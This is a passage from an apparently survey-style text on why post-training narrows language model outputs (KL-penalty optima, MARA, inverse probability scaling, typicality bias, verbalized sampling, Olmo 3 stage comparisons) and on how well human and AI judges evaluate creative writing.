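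Other studies do have human baselines, on narrower tasks. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026) found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were more alike than people's, even after controlling for the structure of the answers. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) reports the same for stories. The human answers in NoveltyBench came from eight colleagues at one institution, a group that probably varies less than the general public.

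The human baseline must also suit the purpose of the measurement. One person asked eight times for the best car would probably give the same answer each time, while eight people might name eight cars. Repeated samples from one model look narrow compared with the eight people but normal compared with the one person. A model that answers millions of users should arguably resemble the group, at least on matters of taste.

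Evaluators also need to check that a measure matches what people mean by "different". They could collect human judgments on many pairs of answers to the same prompts, then choose the measure and threshold that best fit those judgments, instead of fixing 0.8 in advance. Tevet and Berant (2021) ran a smaller test of this kind and found that the best automatic measure of content diversity, an embedding similarity, still did worse than people. Asking a language model to rate similarity is cheaper, but it may share the blind spots of the models that wrote the answers.

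Without such a check, a large rise in measured diversity can be hard to interpret. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, effective rank, a measure closely related to the Vendi score, rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been due to chance, and the labeling model couldn't classify many of the new answers.

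The evaluator should remove invalid answers, draw the same number of samples from each source, and report the share of the most common idea and the number of rarer ones. Suppose 500 people each wrote one metaphor about time, and a group of models chose a river 80% of the time. If 400 of the people also chose a river, the models are no narrower than people on that measure. If only 100 did, the models use the river four times as often.

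## Why training against a grade narrows a model's outputs

Training can narrow a model's outputs even when the grader never rejects a valid answer. This is partly because developers usually train a model to earn a high reward, or grade, while staying close to the starting model, the version before that stage of training. A formula gives the distribution of outputs that best balances these two aims, and it can be very narrow.

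### The best balance of reward and closeness

Let *p*(*y*) be the starting model's probability of writing output *y*, let *r*(*y*) be the reward for that output, and let *q* be the trained model's distribution. Training tries to maximize

J(*q*) = average reward under *q* − *b* × KL(*q*|*p*).

The second term is the KL penalty, which uses the same divergence as *MAUVE*. It penalizes the model for writing text that the starting model would rarely write. The number *b* sets how strong the penalty is.

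Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out a standard derivation of the best possible *q*:

1. Multiply each starting probability by exp(*r*(*y*)/*b*), then divide by the total, *Z*, so that the results add up to 1. Call this new distribution *t*.
2. Since ln *t*(*y*) = ln *p*(*y*) + *r*(*y*)/*b* − ln *Z*, the divergence KL(*q*|*t*) equals KL(*q*|*p*) − (average reward)/*b* + ln *Z*.
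3. Multiply by *b* and rearrange to get J(*q*) = *b* ln *Z* − *b* × KL(*q*|*t*).
4. The first term doesn't depend on *q*. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *t*. So *t* is the optimum.

*Z* cancels when comparing two outputs, which leaves a simple rule:

new odds = starting odds × exp(difference in reward/*b*).

The 60/40 split between output A, about the closure of Mill Bridge, and output B, about the free ferries, gives A a lead of 0.405 in a preference model's scores. If the starting model was equally likely to write either summary, the optimum depends on *b* as follows.

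| Penalty strength *b* | Odds of A over B | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

With *b* at 1, the trained model would reproduce the raters' split, which has odds of 1.5 in favor of A. The model's odds are 1.5 to the power 1/*b*, so at 0.1 a mild majority preference nearly eliminates B. This happens even though the preference model is accurate and the starting model favored neither answer.

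*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that every output the starting model could write keeps a probability above zero, so a 0.03% share for B would still count as avoiding collapse.

### Equal rewards keep the starting odds

If two outputs earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and their relative odds don't change, whatever the value of *b*. Pass-or-fail tests, for example, give every program that passes the same reward.

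Suppose the starting model writes A 50% of the time, B 5% and something invalid 45%, and a perfect grader scores valid outputs 1 and invalid ones 0. With *b* at 0.1, the optimum is about 91% A and 9% B, with almost no errors. B has become more common, but A is still ten times as likely. As *b* approaches zero, the optimum approaches the starting model with its invalid outputs removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model.

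Dymetman treats the filtered model as the natural goal, since it is the closest fully valid distribution to the starting model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, count the same result as a failure because they want every high-reward output to have a high probability. Which standard makes sense depends on where the starting model's odds came from. Odds of ten to one fairly reflect human writing if ten times as many people would write A as B, but there is little reason to keep them if they are an accident of the training data.

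Without the penalty, there isn't even a reason to keep the starting odds, since always returning A would earn the full reward.

### When the target is already narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues use the odds rule to argue that developers often ask for a narrow distribution without realizing it. They describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of *b*. At that value, if two outputs start out equally likely and their rewards differ by only 0.1, the better one is more than 10⁴³ times as likely at the optimum. Training that reached this optimum would have worked as specified, but the model would in practice give only one answer.

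When the better output starts out rarer, *b* determines which output the optimum favors. In one of their simulations, an output with a reward of 0.75 had a starting probability of about 1.7%, and an output with a reward of 1 had about 0.26%. The two are about equally likely at the optimum only when *b* is near 0.13. The optimum favors the output that started out more common when *b* is higher, and the better one when *b* is lower.

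A KL penalty can also run in the other direction, as KL(*p*|*q*), which penalizes the model for neglecting text that the starting model would write. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that developers have overlooked alternatives to the usual direction. GX-Chen and colleagues derived a different formula for the optimum under the reversed penalty, but outputs with equal rewards still keep the odds they had relative to each other in the starting model. Reversing the penalty therefore does not by itself make a rare valid answer more common relative to a common one.

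Their correction, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards instead. Among the sampled outputs that score above some threshold, the software picks the one with the highest starting probability as an anchor, *z*. Every other output *y* above the threshold gets the reward

*r*(*z*) + *b* × ln(*p*(*z*)/*p*(*y*)).

In the example above, A is the anchor and B's reward becomes 1 + 0.1 × ln 10, or 1.23. The added 0.23 exactly offsets A's starting probability being ten times B's, so the optimum gives both the same probability.

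In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favored. With MARA, many runs produced both about equally often.

They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on chat prompts, using a preference model as the grader. On creative prompts, the average number of distinct answers was 4.01 before training, 3.88 to 3.96 after standard training, and 4.14 or 4.62 after training with MARA, depending on the direction of the penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the 4.62 result is much evidence of improvement. Measured by embedding distance, neither version of MARA produced more varied answers than standard training.

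MARA has two weaknesses that these tests don't cover. It equalizes the probabilities of individual texts rather than ideas, so an idea that the model can word in a thousand ways gets a thousand times the probability of an idea with one wording. It also depends heavily on the grader, because a rare invalid output that scores above the threshold gets the same bonus as a rare valid one. Every false acceptance therefore ends up as likely as the best answer.

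### Why models collapse further than the formula predicts

In the experiment with 1 and 2, both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimal model should have kept the starting model's odds of writing each one. But in nearly every standard run, the model stopped producing one of the numbers entirely. Unless the starting model almost never wrote a 2, training must have failed to reach the optimum.

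According to Dymetman, training narrows a model's outputs because a real model can't represent every distribution, so training picks the best one it can represent. One toy example has three valid outputs and two invalid ones. One candidate distribution is close to the filtered model but valid only 93% of the time, while another puts 88% of its probability on a single output and is valid 98% of the time. Applying the objective to Dymetman's numbers shows that the second candidate scores higher whenever the penalty weight *b* is below about 0.06, because the five-point gain in validity then counts for more than the loss of nearly all the variety.

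Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at how probabilities change during training. They study an idealized model that has a separate adjustable score for each output and learns only from average reward. The advantage of an output, *a*, is its reward minus the model's current average. For outputs *i* and *j*, the log of their odds changes at the rate

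*pᵢaᵢ* − *pⱼaⱼ*.

Two outputs with the same reward have the same advantage, but training reinforces the more probable one more strongly because the model samples it more often. This makes that output even more probable, so the next update reinforces it more strongly still.

This effect is slow. Suppose a model writes A 30% of the time, B 20% and something invalid 50%. Solving the equation shows that A's share of the valid outputs rises from 60% to 69% when errors have fallen to 10%, and to 83% when they have fallen to 1%. If there were no errors, no output would score above average and the odds of A against B would stop changing.

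Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective and say that a KL penalty only opposes it. This is too strong when answers earn equal rewards, because the optimum with a penalty then keeps their starting odds relative to one another. But a training run may never reach that optimum, and GX-Chen and colleagues' own runs collapsed despite the penalty. The equation may be a better guide to what happens during training than to the optimum.

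Inverse probability scaling corrects for this narrowing by dividing each output's reward by its share of the current group of samples. Suppose a group of 16 contains 12 copies of A, 3 of B and 1 invalid output, and A and B each have a reward of 1. Each A then gets 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each B gets 1/0.1875 = 5.33, so the copies of A and the copies of B each earn a total of 16. In the idealized model, this scaling makes the output probabilities proportional to reward.

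The researchers tested it on the *HypoSpace* puzzles, which have known sets of valid solutions. They compared it with GRPO, a common method that reinforces answers scoring above their group's average, and with FlowRL, an earlier method meant to match the distribution of rewards. All three methods included a KL penalty. The table shows the share of valid solutions that the trained models found.

| Training method | Cause-and-effect diagrams | 3D structures | Genetic logic |
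|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These gains are large but depend on the settings. On the diagrams, the best combination tried gave 43.9%, while other group sizes and limits on the scaling gave 17.6% to 42.2%.

The method also works only when outputs repeat. In a group of 16 stories, all 16 will be different, so each has a share of 1/16 and the correction multiplies every reward by the same number. To use it on stories, someone would first have to decide which ones count as the same. Making probabilities proportional to reward also suits pass-or-fail grades better than scores on a scale. If ten mediocre answers score 0.5 each and one excellent answer scores 1, the excellent one gets only a sixth of the probability.

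### Raters' taste for familiar text

So far, the reward has been a fair measure of quality or of raters' preferences. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also prefer familiar text, even when it is no better. They call this typicality bias, and they use a base model's probability of writing an output as a measure of how typical the output is. The reward then has two parts:

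*r*(*y*) = usefulness + *a* × ln *p*(*y*),

where *a* is now the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum multiplies *p*(*y*) by *p*(*y*)^(*a*/*b*), so the new probability is proportional to

*p*(*y*)^(1 + *a*/*b*) × exp(usefulness/*b*).

When outputs are equally useful, the bias makes training favor the ones the model was already most likely to write. Training raises their starting probabilities to a power above 1 and rescales them to sum to 1. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, the power is 3, so a 60/40 split becomes 0.216 to 0.064, or 77/23, and a 90/10 split becomes 99.9/0.1.

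The researchers measured the bias with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and estimated how much the helpfulness rating rose with the answer's probability under a base model. The bias was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

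The 0.57 result supports the direction of the bias better than its size. Putting 0.57 straight into the exponent would be a mistake because the researchers fitted it to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole text. The helpfulness scale also differs from a preference model's scores. Some of the effect may also be a legitimate preference, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be more predictable. Jiang and colleagues' ratings also support the direction of the bias, since the predictability of an answer tracked people's opinions at least as well as preference models did.

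### Asking for a distribution

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, which they call verbalized sampling, needs no training. A model that has narrowed to one typical joke about coffee will repeat it whenever it is asked for a joke. But if the prompt asks for five jokes with their probabilities, the typical response is a varied list.

One of the story prompts begins with "Without a goodbye." Asked directly, the model wrote three stories in which a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote one story about an email from a childhood friend, one about the last star going out, and one about a DJ who collapses mid-song.

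Across poems, stories and jokes, the method produced outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct prompting, measured by embedding distance. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for one | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| Ask for a list | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Ask for a list with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

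For jokes, asking for a plain list accounted for over 90% of the improvement, perhaps because the model can avoid repeating jokes already in the list. For stories, nearly all of the improvement came only when the prompt also included a request for probabilities.

Writing several answers at once lowered quality somewhat, but less for larger models, which also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The variety had some practical value in another test, where models wrote 1,000 math problems for training smaller models. Without these problems, the smaller models averaged 32.8% on three math benchmarks. Their average fell to 30.6% after training on problems from direct prompting, but rose to 34.3% with problems from a plain list and 36.1% with problems from verbalized sampling.

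The researchers also followed one model, Tulu 3 70B, through its training stages on the poem task. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With direct prompting, it was 20.8% after fine-tuning on examples and 10.8% after preference optimization. Verbalized sampling kept it at around 30% throughout, so the later models could still write much of what direct prompting no longer produced.

These figures don't fit neatly with typicality bias as the main cause. The bias acts through human preferences, but more than two-thirds of the loss under direct prompting came in the earlier stage, when the model was imitating examples.

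### Three training lines from one base model

Earlier work attributed most of the narrowing to reinforcement learning. In 2024, Robert Kirk and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less varied, both for a single article and across different articles. They used older models, and later researchers could separate the stages of training more finely.

The most detailed study so far comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers release the result of each training stage. One version is the base model, and the other 12 belong to three training lines:

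- **Think:** The base model imitates about 2.3 million worked answers from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning follow.
- **Instruct:** Training starts from the Think model after its first stage. The model then imitates about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, and the same two later stages follow.
- **RL-Zero:** Six versions go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a mixture.

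The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, removed the Think models' reasoning, and measured the average embedding distance between the final answers. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

| Training line | Imitating examples | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
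| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | −7 | 93% |

The Think line lost nearly all of its missing variety before training used any grades or preferences. The Instruct line started from that narrowed model, recovered some variety by imitating more sources, then lost it again in preference optimization. Both lines ended with about the same amount of variety.

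Making the Think models answer without reasoning first restored little or no diversity on most tasks. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used can't solve the problem alone. But they tested only one such change, and verbalized sampling recovered a good deal of variety in Tulu 3.

### Summaries, code and stories

The next table shows the effective number of different answers among the 16, measured by the Vendi score, and their quality. For summaries, quality is how often GPT-4.1-mini preferred the output to the reference text. For code, it is the pass rate on the first attempt. For stories, it is how often GPT-4.1-mini preferred the output to the base model's.

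| Task | Effective answers: base, Instruct, Think | Quality: base, Instruct, Think |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 4.2, 2.5, 2.2 | 26%, 78%, 38% |
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail stories | 3.2, 1.5, 1.6 | 48%, 95%, 98% |
| Summaries of BBC stories (XSum) | 5.2, 1.5, 1.6 | 27%, 95%, 96% |
| HumanEval programs | 2.5, 1.6, 1.7 | 2%, 81%, 88% |
| MBPP programs | 2.8, 1.5, 1.6 | 24%, 38%, 44% |
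| Stories | 6.9, 2.6, 2.6 | (baseline), 97%, 97% |

On the news summaries, quality rose sharply as variety fell. In the Instruct line, preference optimization cut the embedding distance between summaries of the same BBC story from 0.282 to 0.083 and raised the win rate from 52% to 94%. The win rates overstate the models' quality, though, because they compare the models' summaries with CNN and Daily Mail references, which experts in *SummEval* rated below the first three sentences of the article.

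Stories lost the most variety in meaning, even though their wording became more varied. A length-adjusted measure of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while embedding distance, which tracks differences in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A judge comparing two stories at a time would see the better prose and miss the repetition. Embedding similarity is high even between different ideas on one topic, though, so 2.6 effective stories doesn't mean two or three plots.

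For code, the researchers also compared the syntax trees of programs that passed the tests. On MBPP, the average difference between trees fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval it hardly changed, from 0.59 in both the base model and Instruct to 0.53 in Think.

### Losing errors or losing alternatives

Errors add to measured diversity, so removing them can lower it even when the correct answers stay as varied as before. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers and measured diversity among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones. The share of the total drop that also appears among the correct answers is the real narrowing.

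That share was 83% for instructions with checkable formats and 57% to 64% for three sets of math problems. On HumanEval it was below 10%, so nearly all the variety lost there was among broken programs. For MBPP, the paper's text gives 38%, but the averages in its tables imply 62% to 65%, so the 38% may instead be the share from broken programs.

The split is approximate because diversity among correct answers can be measured only for problems that a model solved at least twice in 16 attempts, and the base model solved fewer and probably easier problems than its successors. Summaries and stories have no automatic check for correctness, so nobody knows how much of their larger losses in diversity came from removing bad text.

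### How much of this is the grader's fault?

The biggest loss of variety in this study came in the first stage of the Think line, which copied two other models and used no score, so changing the grader would not have prevented it. But both of those models had already been through post-training, and DeepSeek-R1's developers had trained it with GRPO. Grading may already have narrowed DeepSeek-R1's answers, in which case the Think model inherited the effect.

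Training on grades and preferences narrowed outputs more in the Instruct line, where they were still varied. Preference optimization lowered diversity by 23 points on average. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, reinforcement learning then removed 37% of the base model's diversity, the largest loss at any stage after the first.

The 93% kept by RL-Zero isn't strong evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless, because most of those models had learned little from their grades and so had little chance to narrow. On GSM8K they solved 50% to 61% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Judges preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time.

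One RL-Zero version is a better test. After longer training on code, its first-attempt score on HumanEval rose from the base model's 1.6% to 66.5%. The embedding distance between its outputs also increased, from 0.411 to 0.439, so the large improvement came with no loss of overall diversity. Part of the gain may have come from learning the expected format, since the model's score on MBPP barely changed.

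Karouzos and colleagues suggest removing the KL penalty as one way to preserve variety, because RL-Zero was trained without one. The theory gives no reason to expect this to help, since the penalty keeps the model close to its starting distribution. Think and Instruct also had no KL penalty in their final stages, and diversity rose in one and fell in the other. A fairer comparison would train copies of one base model, each with a different grader, until all were equally accurate, then measure how varied their correct answers were.

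### Do base models win with enough attempts?

If training removes valid approaches, a trained model may do worse than its base model when both get many attempts. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported that models trained with automatically checked rewards did better than their base models with one attempt but worse with many. The result started a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do.

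A base model can overtake a trained model when both get more attempts at each problem. Suppose the base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, while the trained model always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model is far ahead on one attempt, but its pass@*k* stays at 70% as *k* grows. The base model's pass@*k* is 1 − 0.9^*k*, which exceeds 70% at *k* = 12 and reaches 81% at *k* = 16.

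With rewards of 1 and 0, the optimum of the KL formula makes every valid answer more likely than before, so pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, can't fall for any *k*. When it does fall, training has moved the model away from that optimum, or the model has lost ability on some problems while gaining it on others.

*The Choice of Divergence* says pass@*k* often falls, but Karouzos and colleagues' figures are mixed. The table shows the Instruct line immediately before and after reinforcement learning.

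| Benchmark | One attempt: before, after | Sixteen attempts: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77%, 80% | 96.2%, 95.2% |
| Algebra problems | 51.4%, 70.8% | 81.6%, 81.2% |
| Geometry problems | 23.0%, 42.6% | 54.9%, 63.3% |
| HumanEval | 73.3%, 81.2% | 97.0%, 98.2% |
| MBPP | 32.9%, 37.8% | 53.6%, 53.2% |

The algebra results fit the view that training only improves reliability, with a gain of 19 points on one attempt and none on sixteen. The geometry results don't fit it, because the trained model also solved problems that sixteen attempts hadn't solved before training. With longer code training, the RL-Zero model scored 89.6% on HumanEval over sixteen attempts, compared with 26.8% after shorter training and 14% for the base model. A failure to gain new abilities in a short training run is therefore weak evidence that a longer run would also fail, although some of the HumanEval problems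 overlapped with the developers' other training data.

Sixteen attempts may be too few to test Yue and colleagues' claim, which concerns large numbers of samples. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.6 rather than the base model's recommended 1.0, which would have made its attempts more varied.

When the number of attempts is very large, lucky guesses can also inflate pass@*k*. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 99, a model that guesses at random has a 92% chance of getting it right at least once in 256 attempts. This helps a base model that guesses widely more than a trained model that keeps giving the same answer. It is harder to guess a program that passes its tests, so coding problems allow a cleaner comparison if the tests are strict enough.

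The base model's wider range of answers may be of little use to someone who can't check them. That user could take the most common of the 16 answers, which raised the base model's score on GSM8K from 56% to 80%. The final Think model scored 93% with a single answer, and taking the most common of 16 added only 0.4 points.

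## Judging creative writing

Asked for a story about a bridge that closes for repairs, one writer might turn in a comedy about a ferry captain and another a ghost story about the engineer. No test can show which story is right, and comparing them with a reference text would only penalize a story for being different. The grader has to rely on somebody's taste, so it matters how much readers' tastes agree.

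### How far experts agree

The best-known measurement comes from *Art or Artifice?* by Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023). They adapted the Torrance tests, a long-established measure of creative thinking, into 14 yes-or-no questions about a finished story. Eight creative-writing experts helped devise the questions, such as whether the sensory detail makes the fictional world believable.

Ten other experts (writing teachers, literary agents and trained writers) then graded 48 stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*. For each of these, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story of similar length from the same one-sentence plot. Three of the experts read each story without knowing who or what had written it. The table gives the experts' agreement on some of the tests as Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

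| Test | Agreement | *New Yorker* stories passing | Best model's stories passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.27 | 91.7% | 55.6% |
| Character development | 0.31 | 61.1% | 16.7% |
| Ending | 0.48 | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| Original theme and content | 0.66 | 75.0% | 19.4% |
| Rhetorical complexity | 0.66 | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| Average of all 14 tests | 0.41 | 84.7% | 30.0% |

The experts agreed least on coherence, even though it sounds like the most basic requirement, and much more on whether a theme was original. They also agreed more on how many tests a story passed than on individual tests. The correlation between one expert's total and another's was 0.69.

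The experts' 0.69 is probably inflated, because the differences they had to detect were very large. The *New Yorker* stories passed about 12 of the 14 tests on average, and the GPT-3.5 stories passed about one. Ranking the twelve magazine stories against each other would have been much harder.

Even the magazine stories failed about two tests each, and nearly four in ten verdicts on their character development were failures. A rubric that made any one of these tests essential would reject some fiction that a leading magazine had published.

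The three models also acted as graders, using detailed versions of the same questions, and their verdicts had almost no correlation with the experts'. Those models are long out of date, and the result also depends on what the graders are asked. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, cites a study of psychological depth in stories. In that study, models' judgments had an average correlation of 0.51 with people's, reaching 0.68 for empathy, while people's agreement with each other was 0.72 on a related scale.

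### Three benchmarks of story graders

Expert readings are expensive, so newer benchmarks get their labels from other sources. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others reply with stories. Its test has 2,480 pairs of human-written stories, and a grader must pick the story with more upvotes in each pair.

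Raw votes are misleading because a story posted early has longer to collect them. The researchers therefore kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later. They also balanced the lengths, because the longer story had won in 65% of pairs. This cleaning mattered more than the amount of data. A small preference model trained on the 43,827 cleaned pairs beat copies trained on at least several hundred thousand pairs. Accuracy stalled at 65% without the timing rule and at 70% without the length balancing, when the model mostly picked the longer story.

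*Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which is meant to remove objective differences in quality so that only taste is left. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) had the grader choose the best of four stories in each of 1,133 sets.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Best general-purpose judge | Preference models | Models that reason before choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
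| LitBench | 50% | 73% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 78%, trained on its own pairs | 72%, trained on its own pairs |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 50% | (not compared here) | 52.7% | 81.8% |
| StoryAlign | 25% | 66.3% (GPT-4o) | 15% to 50%; 75.0% when trained on stories | (not compared here) |

Preference models built for general chatbot answers do badly on fiction. Four of the eight that Xia and colleagues tested did worse than guessing, so they must have been rewarding something that the preferred stories had less of. Training on stories helps a lot, but accuracy also depends on the base model. With the same story data, one base model reached 75.0% accuracy and another reached 61.4%.

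The first two benchmarks seem to give conflicting results on whether reasoning helps graders. For LitBench, Fein and colleagues trained one grader to answer at once and another to write out its reasons first, in the style of explanations by GPT-4.1. Writing out reasons lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. On WritingPreferenceBench, the graders that reasoned were much more accurate than the others. The LitBench comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better because it changed little else, but it tested only explanations modeled on GPT-4.1's. WritingPreferenceBench compared different kinds of grader, which may also have differed in their training. On that benchmark, general-purpose reasoning models did not beat graders trained for the task, so reasoning alone is unlikely to explain the 81.8% accuracy.

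An average can also hide large differences between genres. Individual models on WritingPreferenceBench scored from 18.2% to 92% depending on the genre. The lowest score is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two responses.

It isn't obvious whose taste a high score represents. LitBench measures popularity on one forum, and when its makers read 50 of the pairs, the winners often had a twist or a good joke. In *StoryAlign*, four language models ranked most of the stories and people checked the rankings. People ranked the stories themselves only when the models strongly disagreed, so a judge could do well on *StoryAlign* partly by sharing other models' taste. For about 30,000 of the 100,000 training pairs, the researchers also assumed that a person's story is better than a model's rewrite of it, which they checked on 20 examples.

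Fein and colleagues tested their trained model on new stories by having it rank 64 AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts. Crowd workers tended to prefer the story it ranked first to the one it ranked last. This result is encouraging, but the best and worst of 64 stories are about the easiest pair to tell apart.

### Full marks for every machine-written story

Judges' scores for single stories bunch near the top, as they do for other kinds of text. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) uses 100 stories from r/WritingPrompts and 100 from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 people, mostly not literary experts, and one judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without being told where each story came from.

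The readers gave the human stories 3.16 for creativity and the machine-written ones 3.27, a difference well within chance. The judge gave the human stories 4.90 and all 100 machine-written stories 5. It also gave every machine-written story full marks on five other qualities, including originality. Because these scores are identical, they can't be used to rank the machine-written stories, and a model trained with them as a reward would have nothing to learn from.

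The judge's scores did vary on the human stories, but they matched the readers' scores only weakly. Kendall's tau was 0.31 for elaboration (richness of detail), 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

Some of this weakness comes from the readers' ratings. Each story had only 2.2 ratings on average, so even a perfect grader would have looked mediocre when compared with them. Most of the readers were native Italian speakers, and they could choose an Italian version of each story. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, which may have made them read more like model-written ones. The judge is also an older open model.

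Newer judges have a similar bias, at least in academic writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 compared sections of real academic papers with sections that models had written for the same papers. They preferred the model's section 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, and always preferred it when they graded with a standard rubric. The researchers reasonably assume that the experts' original sections are better, but readers did not confirm this case by case.

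*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports more favorable results for AI judges. On 100 samples, its judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, compared with 91.6% agreement between people. If most of the stories got similar marks, though, much of that agreement would be due to chance. People agreed with each other more about quality than about diversity.

### Expert taste and everybody else's

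A judge that agrees with ordinary readers may be wrong by experts' standards. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates and students of leading writing programs to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 of those authors.

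Two groups of readers compared pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. The first group was 28 readers with the same training as the writers. Most of them were the writers themselves, but none judged their own work. The second group was 516 college-educated general readers. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage.

| Readers | Prompted AI: style | Prompted AI: quality | Fine-tuned AI: style | Fine-tuned AI: quality |
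|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

The paper's main results are odds ratios, which make these gaps look larger. It gives an odds ratio of 0.13 for the trained writers' judgments of the prompted AI's quality and describes preferences of this size as six- to eight-fold. The ratio divides the odds of choosing an AI passage by the odds of choosing a human one. In a two-way choice, each is the inverse of the other, so the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage. The square root of 0.13 is 0.36, and odds of 0.36 correspond to the 27% in the table. The figures for the fine-tuned model are the paper's own and fit the same conversion.

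With ordinary prompting, the two groups had opposite preferences. A preference model trained on the general readers' choices would have steered a chatbot toward prose that the trained writers disliked.

General readers also disagreed among themselves. Kappa for quality was 0.41 among the trained writers and only 0.08 among general readers. This limits how well any grader can do. If two readers make the same choice with probability *a*, even a grader that always picks the majority's favorite can match a single reader no more often than

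0.5 + √((*a* − 0.5)/2).

A kappa of 0.08 with a 57/43 split means two general readers agreed about 55% of the time, so a grader could match an individual reader's choices at most about 66% of the time. For the trained writers, the same calculation gives 77% agreement and a ceiling of about 87%. LitBench's 78% doesn't contradict these limits, because predicting the majority of a large crowd is easier.

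Fine-tuning changed the trained writers' opinion of the AI passages, possibly because it removed habits they recognized. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the writers liked a passage less the more confidently the detector flagged it, but clichés and similar features accounted for only about a sixth of that link. The passages are much shorter than a story, so the result applies more to prose style than to plot.

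### Higher marks, less variety

Stories can get better marks individually while becoming less varied as a group. Doshi and Hauser (2024) showed this with human writers in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated six stories each.

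Access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Usefulness ratings, which covered things like whether the story could become a publishable book, rose by 3.7% and 9.0%, respectively. People who had scored low on a separate creativity test gained the most.

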